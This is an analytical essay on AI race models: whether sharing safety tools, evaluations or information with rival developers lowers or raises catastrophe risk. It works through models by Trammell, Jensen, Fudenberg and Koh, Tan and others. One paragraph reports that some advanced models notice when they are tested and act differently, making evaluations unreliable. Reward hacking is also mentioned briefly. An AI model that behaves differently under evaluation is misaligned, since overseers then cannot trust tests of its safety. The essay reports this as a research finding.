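*Safety Not Guaranteed* proves only part of this, for states tied at level 2, provided that a partial attempt is safe enough and a level 1 version has a middling chance of success. The total danger then rises with the danger of an attempt up to some threshold, and drops to a lower, constant value beyond it. In the example at enmity 0.3, the threshold is 21%, and a tool that lowers the danger of an attempt to just below that raises the total from 8.7% to about 22%. For a leader and a laggard, the paper relies on numerical calculations over a wide range of settings. It reports much the same pattern with more than two racers, and in a version where no level of knowledge is perfectly safe.

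The danger jumps suddenly partly because the states have so few options. Until a state in the model reaches level 3, it can only wait or choose between at most two versions, so a slight improvement can change its whole plan. A real developer could go a little further with each improvement, so the danger would probably rise more gradually.

The effect also depends on the focus on the safest equilibrium. At enmity 0.3 and a danger of 25%, two tied states might make partial attempts, with an 8.7% chance of disaster. But if each expects the other to go to full strength, its best reply is to do the same, and the chance of disaster is about 26%. The tool that cuts the danger to 16% leads to about a 17% chance of disaster in either case. It roughly doubles the chance of disaster for rivals who trusted each other to hold back, and reduces it by about a third for rivals who didn't. To predict a tool's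 effect, an outsider would therefore need to know how the rivals are behaving, as well as what is at stake for them.

The paper gives fully autonomous weapons as an example of restraint. Major military powers have held off on deploying them for fear of civilian deaths or accidental escalation, and a partial advance in safety might persuade them to go ahead while large dangers remain. The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share a result until it can reduce the danger substantially. They could also make a less powerful version safer, so that states have a reason to choose it over the riskier one. The paper also says that sharing safety research is not always harmful, since highly hostile states may already be willing to use their most powerful weapons.

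### When developers have to pay for safety

The states in this race choose among versions but don't spend anything on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models firms that spend on safety. Each firm buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version of the model, any firm can cause a disaster in which everyone loses the prize.

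The firm's performance is p = B × Xp^β, where Xp is the computing power it spends on performance. Its safety is

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

where Xs is the computing power it spends on safety, and s is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster, so s = 5 means five chances in six. A and B are how productive the two kinds of spending are, and α and β are how well each scales. The last term captures the cost of making a more capable system safe. A large θ means that safety becomes much harder as performance rises.

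The paper's main result concerns cheaper computing power, which is not a safety tool because it helps with everything. For identical firms, cheaper computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is smaller than α/β. Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of spending, so that α/β is 1, and a price cut leads a firm to spend four times as much on each. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41%. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 29%. Jensen and his co-authors tested this result by computing equilibria at many settings but did not prove it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) also found that extra resources can raise or lower the danger, depending on whether the number of firms is past a certain point. In their model, more resources per firm always bring powerful AI sooner.

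In a separate post, *Safety and performance with competing managers*, Jensen makes safety cheaper for two identical firms by raising A. Safety and performance both improve. The firms use some of what they save on safety to compete, which offsets part of the safety gain.

To estimate the size of the effect in a simple case, suppose that α, β, θ and B all equal 1 and that a firm loses only the prize in a disaster. In equilibrium, each firm's odds of avoiding a disaster, s, satisfy s(s − 1) = 2A. With A = 10, s is 5, and the chance that at least one firm causes a disaster is 30.6%. If a tool doubled A to 20 and both firms kept their spending the same, s would rise to 10 and the chance of a disaster would fall to 17.4%. But each firm cuts its computing power for safety by about 16% and raises its computing power for performance by more than a fifth. So s rises only to 6.8 and the chance of a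 disaster falls only to 23.9%, which is about half the reduction the tool would have brought if spending had not changed.

As in the release example, the higher performance is risk compensation and the smaller safety budget is crowding out. Someone who looked only at what the firms released would miss the smaller budget.

The offset is partial because performance costs money as well as adding danger. To cancel the gain, a firm would have to double its performance relative to its safety spending, and that much extra computing power would not be worth the price. If performance were free and firms paid only for safety, their odds would stay at 1 whatever A was, and the offset would be full, as it is for the two firms on the frontier curve. Real AI developers spend heavily on computing power, which is a reason to expect a smaller offset than in the frontier example. That reason is weaker for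 release decisions, because a laboratory that has already trained a powerful system has paid most of the cost of building it.

### A tool for one recipient

Most of these results describe a technology that becomes safer for both sides at once, as when someone publishes a safety method openly. A gift from one rival to another is different because the giver already has the tool and may already have changed its plans.

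In Jensen and colleagues' paper, the closest case to a gift of safety tools is cheaper computing power for one firm. If the discount is large enough, the firm pulls so far ahead that its rivals can barely compete, and it can spend freely on safety. A smaller discount can make a disaster more likely. In a later post, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen explains that a disadvantaged firm may be dangerous in this model because every firm keeps some chance of winning, so one that falls behind tries riskier strategies. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a firm that can't win does no harm because only the winner can cause a disaster.

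In *Information in risky technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that when the losers of a race can also cause a disaster, policymakers should focus on the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. A safety tool shared this way would go to the developer with the least catching up to do.

The equations of *Safety Not Guaranteed* can also describe one developer giving a safety tool to a rival. In this example, enmity stays at 0.3, and the tool cuts the danger of a full-strength attempt from 25% to 16% for whoever has it.

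| Chance that the race ends in disaster | Nobody has the tool | Only the giver has it | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giver at level 2, recipient at level 1 | 3.7% | 9.8% | 17.1% |
| Both at level 2 | 8.7% | 21.6% | 16.8% |

A recipient that is behind waits if it lacks the tool, because a modest chance of winning doesn't justify a 25% chance of disaster. With the tool, the risk is worth taking, so the recipient starts making attempts and the leader moves to full strength too. Sharing the tool raises the overall risk of disaster from 9.8% to 17.1%.

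When the two developers are level, the recipient stops holding back even before the tool is shared. The giver uses the tool and goes to full strength, and the recipient would almost certainly lose if it held back, so it also goes to full strength with its more dangerous version. Sharing the tool then lowers the danger from 21.6% to 16.8%, which is still about twice the level before the tool existed. The working paper has a separate result on whether close races are safer in general, but the gap matters here because a recipient that is behind is still somewhat cautious, and sharing can make it less so.

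## Does it matter which kind of safety tool is shared?

The tool in the last example made a risky attempt less dangerous for whoever had it. A developer could instead share something that makes safety knowledge grow faster, such as a better way to see what is happening inside an AI model, or computing power for safety researchers on both sides. In a model that two economists published in September 2026, making it less dangerous to push capability beyond what current safety knowledge can cover encourages racing, while making that knowledge grow faster encourages pacing, which means keeping capability within that limit.

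### A race against a rising threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (the maximum). A firm's capability is all the progress it has made so far. A safety threshold represents the capability that alignment research, or society's institutions, can cope with at the time. It rises at a steady speed g, which lies between zero and one, so a firm at full speed always advances faster than the threshold.

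There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, the firms share a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit at any moment is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

In the simplest version, the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ, however far ahead the leader has gone. Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β, but a disaster may strike at the rate λ. If both pace, their profits grow at only g(α − β), with no danger. Pacing together is better for both of them when

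λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Below this cutoff, pacing can't last. Whatever its rival does, a firm that races is never behind, so it does at least as well as it would if both raced.

A higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, applies to a leader whose rival always races. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed for a while, it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth but avoids the hazard. When λ exceeds this cutoff, the leader does better by slowing down, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

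The table sets α at 2 and β at 1.

| Hazard above the threshold (λ) | Speed of the threshold (g) | Cutoffs | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Pacing only |
| 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Racing and pacing |

Suppose the firms begin in the top row and are pacing, and someone publishes a way of containing systems that nobody fully understands, which halves the danger of running ahead. The firms stop pacing, and the chance of a disaster rises from zero to about 30% per unit of time (the time a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability). If the firms had already been racing, the same method would have cut that chance from about 50% to 30%. As in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the effect of a tool depends on whether the rivals were holding back.

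Suppose instead that someone publishes research methods that raise g from 0.5 to 0.8. A firm that keeps to the threshold then gives up a fifth of its full speed rather than half. The hazard of 0.7 is above both cutoffs, so pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

The firms gain from either tool. With a discount rate of 3, which Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, each firm's expected profits are worth 0.40 times its starting profit rate if both pace in the top row, 0.43 times if both race at the halved hazard, and 0.45 times if both pace at the faster threshold. The firms would welcome the containment method even though it ended a safe arrangement, because they lose only future profit in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took losses to society into account.

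### How far the contrast holds

If the hazard grows with distance, a faster threshold also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms end up less far ahead of the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the loss of racing's speed advantage is at least as strong as this effect, so long as each extra unit of distance adds no more hazard than the one before. But the difference may be small. If the hazard is proportional to distance, faster safety progress can't always rule out racing, however close g gets to one. Solving their equations with the same α, β and discount rate shows that racing always remains an equilibrium if each unit of distance adds less than 4 to the hazard.

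Many safety tools are single discoveries, which raise the threshold once without changing how fast it rises. The cutoffs then stay the same. Two pacing firms would run at full speed to the new threshold and then resume pacing, so all of the gain would go into capability and the danger would stay at zero.

A single lift of the threshold matters more when the firms are already past it. In the top row, two level firms will pause and let the threshold catch up only if they are less than about 0.035 units above it. Beyond that, they lose too much by waiting, so they race. Firms 0.1 units above the threshold would therefore race, but a tool that raised it by 0.08 would lead them to pause, if each expected the other to do the same. Raising g to 0.8 would also lead them to pause, because they would then be willing to wait at distances up to about 0.13.

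The model also assumes that both firms face the same threshold, so the giver can never be safer than the recipient. It therefore describes a safety method that everyone receives at once, such as a published paper, better than a gift from one rival to another. In the model, neither firm can affect how fast the threshold moves. In reality, a shared tool might crowd out some of the recipient's own safety research, so safety knowledge would speed up less than the giver hoped. Racing might also slow the threshold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing weakens large parts of technical safety research.

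A further assumption is that there is a safe point at which to wait. Gan's model of three competing laboratories has no such point, because safety knowledge reduces the hazard by a proportion and never removes it. In his illustrative baseline scenario, the laboratories put half their computing power into capability research and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If each month of safety research produced 25% more protection, the risk would fall to 63% at the same pace. But the laboratories raise the share for capability research to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements he tried, this speeding up cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. The laboratories speed up because, once they know more about safety, there is less danger left for another month of waiting to remove.

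His figures also include a case where better safety research makes developers more cautious, the reverse of risk compensation. When safety research is only three quarters as productive as in the baseline, the laboratories put 95% of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows, and the risk is 89%. Raising productivity to the baseline would cut the risk to 81% if they kept the same allocation. Instead they slow down, because waiting for safety research was nearly pointless before and is now worthwhile, and the risk falls to 75%. Faster safety research therefore encourages safer building most strongly where developers can wait safely, or where safety research had been too weak to be worth waiting for. Elsewhere, developers are more likely to offset part of the benefit by taking more risk.

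### Safer mid-level systems or safer frontier systems

Most tools also reduce danger more at some levels of capability than at others. Trammell advises people who want to avoid risk compensation to favour work that makes less capable systems safer. Ideally, the work would make it much safer to deploy the medium-capability system a developer was going to deploy anyway, but not much safer to deploy the more capable one the developer was holding back out of fear.

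His model of a single developer shows why. When k = 1 and safety work is 2, the developer chooses a capability of 1. The table compares three tools, each of which halves some part of the danger.

| The tool halves the danger of | Survival if the developer changes nothing | Capability it then chooses | Survival after it responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no tool) | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| The first unit of capability | 78% | 1 | 78% |
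| Every unit | 78% | 3 | 47% |
| Every unit after the first | 61% | 3 | 37% |

The tool for mid-level systems does not change how much further capability reduces the chance of survival. The developer has no new reason to go further, so people keep the whole benefit. The tool for frontier systems does not make the system the developer would otherwise have built any safer, and it leads the developer to build a much more dangerous one.

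The ranking reverses when a developer is already at its performance ceiling. If the ceiling is 3 and safety work is 4, the chance of survival is 47%. Halving the danger of the first unit of performance raises it to 54%, while halving the danger of the other two raises it to 61%, because the developer cannot respond by increasing performance. Tools for mid-level systems therefore suit cautious rivals, and tools for frontier systems suit rivals already going as fast as they can.

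Trammell gives another reason to work on the most capable systems. If developers already put most of their safety effort into models they are about to release, outside help with those models may replace that effort. Help with systems that are years away is less likely to do so.

He also thinks the choice should depend on how much the recipient values life without AI. For example, he supposes that people in the United States value it more than people in China because their country is richer. Safety work that mainly reduces the added risk from further capability would then cause more risk compensation if it applied to American-style systems than if it applied to Chinese ones. But he says the comparison would reverse if decision-makers in China had more to lose. It is hard to see how a giver would find out which was true.

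### Small improvements, large improvements and slow responses

A tool that lowers danger may have to lower it a lot to help, as in the example from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where the turning point was a danger of about 17%. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar tipping point, but no later stage where a larger cut makes up for the loss of pacing. Three successive tools that each cut the hazard by 15% would lower it from 0.7, the top row of the earlier table, to 0.60, 0.51 and then 0.43. The first two would leave pacing possible and the third would end it, so seeing the first two do no harm would give no warning about the third.

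Tools that speed up safety knowledge have no such tipping point in the constant-hazard version. Every increase in g makes pacing easier to sustain, and once g passes 0.65, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. This is a reason to publish knowledge-building methods as they arrive, and to be warier of steadily releasing methods that each make running ahead slightly less dangerous. But if the rivals are already racing, withholding those methods leaves the race more dangerous.

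Trammell also recommends safety work that developers can respond to only after a long delay. For example, a fix for systems already in use would protect people immediately, while a developer that wanted to offset the added safety by taking more risk would first have to train a new system. A method that arrives just before a release decision gives much less of this temporary benefit, because the developer can change its decision the same day.

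### Tools that reveal danger

Evaluations test what an AI system can do and how it behaves, but they don't make it safer by themselves. *Against racing to AGI* distinguishes them from research that extends the range of capability developers can handle safely. Evaluations track that range and the frontier, so developers know when they need to hold back.

Evaluations can therefore change a developer's conduct without reducing the risk that each unit of capability adds. For example, the developer with k = 1 that credited outsiders with twice their real safety work chose a capability of 3 when that work was 2. An evaluation that corrected the mistake would lower its capability to 1 and raise the chance of survival from 22% to 61%.

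An evaluation can also show a developer that building is safer than it thought. A developer that thought safety work was only 1 would build nothing dangerous, and an accurate test would encourage it to go ahead, lowering survival from 100% to 61%. Evaluations encourage safer building when the recipient underestimates the danger and more risk-taking when it overestimates it. Trammell suggests sharing them when the sharer thinks the developer underestimates the risk, and he accepts that they might backfire in other ways.

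Evaluations that let rivals see each other's progress also make it harder to race in secret. In another version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's new capability stays hidden, and earns nothing, until the firm deploys it after a fixed lag. The firm can use the lag to build a lead before its rival reacts, and a longer lag makes this more tempting.

With a hazard of 0.7, a threshold speed of 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, pacing holds only if the lag is shorter than about 0.20 units of time. A tool that cut the hazard to 0.6 would reduce the longest workable lag to about 0.09, even though pacing would still look possible in the version without a lag. Raising the threshold speed to 0.6 would extend that limit to about 0.55. When information is slow, a small cut in the hazard can therefore make pacing fail, and better information can prevent this. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could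 reveal internal progress through an evaluator inside the company, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

### Tools that look stronger than they are

The single developer was more dangerous when it overrated safety work and less dangerous when it underrated it. A shared tool can cause either mistake. Suppose a developer with k = 1 has safety work of 2, and a new tool raises it to 2.4, but the developer believes the tool has raised it to 4. The developer then increases its capability from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 61% to 29%.

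If instead the tool raises safety work to 4 but the developer believes it is only 2.4, the developer raises its capability to 1.4, and survival rises to 70%. In this example, the tool makes people safer as long as the developer believes it has less than half its real effect. Trammell therefore recommends work that lowers risk by more than people think. He mentions secret safety work as the extreme case, but notes that a laboratory usually can't apply an insight it doesn't know about. A giver that understated a tool's value would also risk the recipient not installing it.

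A commenter on Trammell's post concluded that when a project has reduced risk by much less than people believe, it is worth spending time telling them so, and Trammell agreed. The commenter compared not telling them to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates what it does for the environment.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present gains in raw performance as progress on safety. They can do this because scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise with general capability. A rival that adopted a method because it improved those scores might get a more powerful model and very little protection.

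Tests can also mislead when a model notices it is being tested and behaves differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that some advanced models have begun to do this. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 talked so often about being tested that Apollo's evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Sharing such a test could give several developers the same false confidence.

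Errors of this kind are particularly harmful with tools that are supposed to raise the safety threshold. If two pacing firms both believe the threshold is slightly higher than it is, they will pace slightly above the real one. With a constant hazard, they face the same danger as if they were racing, and neither has any reason to slow down. If the hazard instead grows gradually with distance above the threshold, a small mistake brings only a small hazard.

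### Tools that also add capability

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a safety method that also made each step of capability more profitable could raise α. If α rose from 2 to 2.5 in the top row of the earlier table, the cutoffs would rise to 0.75 and 1.25. At a hazard of 0.7, only racing would then remain, the same result as halving the hazard. The added profit can cause this even if the firms feel no safer. If the method also raised g to 0.8, the cutoffs would be 0.3 and 0.5, and only pacing would remain.

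In Trammell's single-developer model, the kind of usefulness matters too. With k = 1 and safety work of 2 again, survival starts at 61%. If a method doubles the value of each unit of capability, the developer raises capability from 1 unit to 1.5 and survival falls to 47%. But if the method adds a fixed benefit to every system, including a perfectly safe one, the developer has more to lose, and a benefit worth 1 would lead it to build nothing dangerous. So a method that makes modest systems more valuable encourages caution, while one whose benefits grow with capability encourages building more capable systems.

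Bucknall and colleagues (2025) examined where cooperation between geopolitical rivals is likely to cause capability spillover. They considered four research areas and asked whether working together could advance the frontier, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

| Area | Spillover into capability | Other main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, or ways to check claims about AI systems and computing power | Unlikely when it only confirms what the owner already knows | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security; a rival might hide a back door that lets it fake compliance |
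| Protocols, such as safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents | Minimal, because they write down knowledge that everyone has | Countries may bend the standards to their own interests |
| Infrastructure, such as testing software and shared computing power | Possible, because the same resources can serve capability research, though the contribution may be small | Misuse and tampering |
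| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, but methods for drawing out a model's best performance can also improve it | Tests of weapons-related abilities may reveal secrets |

Evaluation methods can be hard to separate from methods that improve capabilities. Asking a model to "think step by step" helps testers find the most it can do, but it also improves the model's performance on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. A precise test of a dangerous ability can also serve as a target for someone trying to create that ability.

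Bucknall and colleagues concluded that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals to work on together, though they did not advise against the others. Bengio and colleagues also list verification, along with risk-management standards, as something competitors can share with little disadvantage. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus exchanging safety information. Their list also includes risk evaluations, but the two lists are compatible if rivals share tests for problems such as false or biased answers and keep their methods for drawing out dangerous abilities private.

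Bucknall and colleagues assessed the risks of cooperation and did not measure how much safety each area would add. In the models in this section, verification and protocols give a recipient little reason to speed up, because they don't make a dangerous system much less dangerous or more profitable. For the same reason, they would do little to protect anyone from a system that a determined rival had already decided to build. Verification could also help rivals see whether the other side is still pacing.

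Commercial incentives may keep some of the more directly protective tools private. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that laboratories may be reluctant to share reliable fixes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, because these fixes also make a model a better product. If a laboratory shared such a fix, a competitor's next model would probably be safer at any given capability, but the competitor would also gain more by making it more capable.

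## How does a safer rival change the giver's own behaviour?

Sharing a safety tool with a rival doesn't make the giver's own systems safer if the giver already uses the tool, but it may change how the giver behaves. A safer rival is less likely to cause a disaster that hurts everyone, so the giver has less reason to rush to deploy first. The tool may also help the rival catch up and show it how advanced the giver is.

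No published model of an AI race seems to give a safety tool to one side only. *Safety Not Guaranteed* makes the technology safer for both states at once. The closest model, in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), lets two rival states differ in how safe their systems are, but neither helps the other. The figures below for the effect of a gift are inferences from adding one to published equations, not results the papers report.

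### Less reason to deploy first

A developer may deploy a dangerous system because it thinks a rival would otherwise deploy a more dangerous one. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". His example is Elon Musk, who launched xAI to counter what he saw as misaligned AI from OpenAI and Google.

In Tan's model, the first state to deploy artificial general intelligence wins a prize worth V and pays a cost I. A disaster costs each side D. If the giver's system is safe with probability π₁ and the rival's with probability π₂, the giver gains this much by deploying first instead of letting the rival do so:

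π₁V − I + D(π₁ − π₂)

The last term is the saviour premium. Suppose that I = 10 and D = 100, and that the giver's system is 90% likely to be safe and the rival's 82%. The premium is then 8, and the giver would rather deploy than come second once the prize is worth 2.2. If a gift raises the rival's chance of being safe to 87%, the premium falls to 3 and the giver prefers to deploy only once the prize is worth 7.8.

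The premium grows with D, so the developers who most fear a disaster have the most reason to rush, and a safer rival would reduce that reason most for them. If the two sides are equally safe, D drops out of the formula and the prospect of a disaster, however large, deters neither side. This result relies on Tan's assumption that if one side holds back, the other deploys anyway, so waiting can't prevent the disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, waiting can help, because a state may master the technology before anyone gambles.

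A gift can also shorten the time the recipient holds back. By the same formula, a recipient that accepts that its own system is the more dangerous one has a reason to let the giver go first until the prize reaches about 22. After the gift, it would deploy at about 15. Without the gift, a giver that understood this could have waited until the prize was nearly 22 without losing the race, so the gift takes away some of its time. The giver would lose less time if the recipient already thought its own system was the safer one, because the recipient was then not holding back for this reason.

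How much a safer rival calms the leader depends on how much worse a disaster is than defeat. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an attempt to deploy has a fixed chance of achieving nothing, so a tool that prevents a disaster gives the laggard a victory instead. Suppose a tool cuts the laggard's chance of causing a disaster from 11% to 1% and raises its chance of winning from 3% to 13%. At enmity 0.9, where defeat is 90% as bad as a disaster, the leader's expected loss from the attempt falls only from 0.137 to 0.127. At enmity 0.5, it falls from 0.125 to 0.075, but the laggard wouldn't have made such a dangerous attempt at that level of enmity.

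If a rival's disaster would destroy the prize, making the rival safer can give the giver a reason to compete harder, because the prize becomes more certain. Jensen and colleagues' model of firms that buy computing power shows this effect. Suppose that, in the earlier example, only the giver has the tool that doubles the productivity of safety spending, and it then shares the tool. The recipient cuts its computing power for safety by 18% and raises its performance by 16%. The giver raises its own performance by 6%, and its chance of causing a disaster rises from 12.4% to 12.8%. The overall chance of a disaster still falls, from 27.4% to 23.9%, because the recipient is much safer.

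### When the laggard catches up

In its second main result, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a capable laggard in a hostile race is more dangerous while it is behind than after it catches up. While behind, it can compete only by deploying the most advanced version it can build, which it doesn't understand well. Once level, it can deploy an equally powerful version with much less danger. If the rivalry is mild, or the laggard has little chance of winning, it prefers to wait while it is behind and starts taking risks only after it catches up, so the race is safer with a gap.

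The paper proves this for cases where a partial attempt is safe enough, a full-strength attempt is moderately dangerous, and knowledge grows either very slowly or very fast. Numerical calculations suggest that it holds more widely.

The table uses settings from the paper's chart of this result. A full-strength attempt has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, and a partial attempt has a 1% chance. Each state has a 1% chance per period of reaching the next level of knowledge. The tool lets the laggard deploy its version as safely as the leader could deploy an equally powerful one.

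| Enmity | Laggard's chance of winning with one attempt, without the tool | Race ends in disaster: laggard behind, no tool | Laggard behind, with the leader's tool | Laggard level with the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3% | 40.7% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 7.8% | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 6.7% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| 0.15 | 3% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 6.8% |

The laggard in the first row gambles even though its attempt is nearly four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. It would almost certainly lose by waiting, and such a hostile state considers losing nearly as bad as the disaster. The tool gives the laggard most of the safety it would gain by catching up. In the other rows, the laggard waits without the tool and starts making attempts once it has it.

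The gift doesn't make the leader more cautious in any row. In the first three, the leader makes partial attempts with or without it. In the last, the leader would wait to master the technology without the gift, but makes attempts with it because its rival now does. The leader's expected payoff improves only in the first row, from −0.51 to −0.48. At enmity 0.5 it falls from −0.08 to −0.30, because a laggard that had been waiting now has a good chance of winning. A self-interested leader would therefore share the tool only with a rival that was already making attempts.

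The first two rows differ only in how well the less advanced version of the technology works, yet the danger without the tool is about five times as high in the first. A gift that made a weak laggard more capable but not much safer could therefore do great harm. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that a laggard with little chance of winning acts more recklessly as it starts to catch up. The paper cautions outside powers against using the result to justify narrowing or widening the gap between two rivals, since reducing enmity may work better.

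The two firms on the frontier curve have no such reason to slow down when they are level. Suppose safety work is worth 4 to the giver and only 2 to the recipient, enmity is 1, and no performance ceiling is within reach. The giver chooses a performance of 1.66 and the recipient 1.17. Once the gift makes them level, both choose 2, so the giver builds a system about a fifth more capable because its rival is closer. The chance of avoiding a disaster is 37% before and after. Whether closeness slows rivals down or speeds them up depends partly on what the laggard can do once it is level. The states can match their earlier performance more safely, but the firms have a reason to turn all the added safety into performance.

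A safety gift might also keep a struggling laboratory in the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect the arrival of AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A safety gift that let one more firm compete seriously could therefore push the giver towards speed, unless that firm put safety first.

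*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a reason why a smaller gap can slow the leader. A leader may hold its capability at the safety threshold while its rival catches up, and the two can then pace together. The leader gives up its advantage by waiting, so waiting is worthwhile only if the advantage is small. With a constant hazard of 0.7, a threshold speed of 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, as in the earlier examples, a leader on the threshold will slow down if it is less than about 0.1 units ahead and race otherwise.

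The leader must also believe that the rival will pace once it has caught up. For a leader 0.05 units ahead, racing from the start is worth 0.370 times its current profit rate. Slowing down is worth 0.383 times that rate if the rival then paces, but only 0.361 if the rival keeps racing. A gift that helped the rival close the gap would therefore encourage the leader to slow down only if the leader trusted the rival to do the same.

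### What a gift reveals

Giving away a safety tool can also reveal how capable the giver is. For example, sharing a method for controlling very advanced systems suggests that the giver has such systems or expects to have them soon. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies what happens when rivals learn about each other's capability. It adds luck to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which precautions lower a team's score, so that a state with a lower score can still win. A quantity called decisiveness measures how much a small lead matters.

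States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little to gain by cutting precautions and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. States that learn they are close, however, may cut precautions drastically. When the higher score always wins, the leader's precautions equal its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, at which there is no danger. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses precautions of 0.5, so deploying its system carries a 50% chance of disaster. A leader that is only 0.09 ahead chooses 0.1, which raises the chance to 90%.

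Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which both sides know each other's capability with races in which each state knows only its own. Open races are safer when luck matters a lot, but secrecy is safer when races are highly decisive, meaning that a small lead is enough to win. In their main example, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6. They expect decisiveness to be low in the early stages of research, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and high near the end. That would make a gift that reveals capability safer early in a race than late.

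They illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s, the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and built its own quickly. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have prevented some of this build-up. By contrast, the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed American leaders that the two countries were closer than they had thought, and President Eisenhower sped up the American satellite programme. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases show how information changed the speed of the programmes, but offer little evidence of how much care the countries took over safety.

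A gift from a leader to a laggard could therefore make both sides more careful or less. If the laggard learns that it is hopelessly behind, it may give up or take more care, and the leader has less reason to rush. If it learns that the lead is small, it may cut precautions, and a leader that expects this has a reason to cut its own. But the model assumes that both states learn each other's exact capability. The recipient of a gift would get only a vague idea of the giver's capability, and the giver would learn nothing directly about the recipient's, though it might later learn more from the recipient's technical questions. A giver worried about revealing its capability could share tools designed for its older systems, but these might do less for the recipient's newest ones.

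Tan reaches a similar conclusion about verification. If reliable monitoring shows the leader that its rival is years from deploying, the leader can stop rushing. But a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. He suggests sharing the prize between the rivals, so that coming second is less disastrous.

### Can a gift serve as a promise to slow down?

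Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also found that a firm can sometimes benefit by committing to go slower, if its rivals believe the commitment. The rivals then slow down too, which makes the race safer. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, this can leave all firms better off. A cautious government project could have a similar effect on private competitors.

The two firms on the frontier curve behave this way. With safety work at 2 and enmity at 1, each chooses a performance of 1, the chance of avoiding a disaster is 37%, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.18. If one firm could bind itself to a performance of 0.5, the other would do best to cut its own to 0.78. The chance of avoiding a disaster would rise to 53%, and the committed firm's expected payoff would rise to 0.21, even though it would be less likely to win. But once its rival had cut its performance, the firm would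 do better still by going back up to 0.92, so the rival has no reason to believe a promise to stay at 0.5.

Giving away a safety tool doesn't solve this problem, because although the giver can't take the tool back, it can still go as fast as it likes. In the frontier example, sharing the tool made the giver go faster, and a recipient that understood why would expect this. The gift would work as a commitment only if it came with a limit on the giver's speed that the recipient could check.

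A gift might still help by persuading the recipient that the giver is willing to slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this kind of trust with two firms that advance until they stop permanently. Each firm notices that the other has stopped only after a random delay. In one example, if the rival would reciprocate, stopping first is worthwhile only when the average delay is shorter than 15 units of time. With longer delays, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium.

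In a version of the model where some firms would never stop, each firm must judge how likely its rival is to stop too. If trust is too low, both race until a disaster. With moderate trust, they may both stop at once or both race. With high trust, two firms that are willing to stop will almost certainly do so.

At moderate levels of trust, learning sooner that a rival has stopped can make it harder for firms to agree to stop. If each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop, they can agree to stop together when this news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. With a somewhat shorter delay, the agreement fails because each would rather keep going until it sees proof that the other has stopped. When the delay falls below about 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile because the rival notices so quickly.

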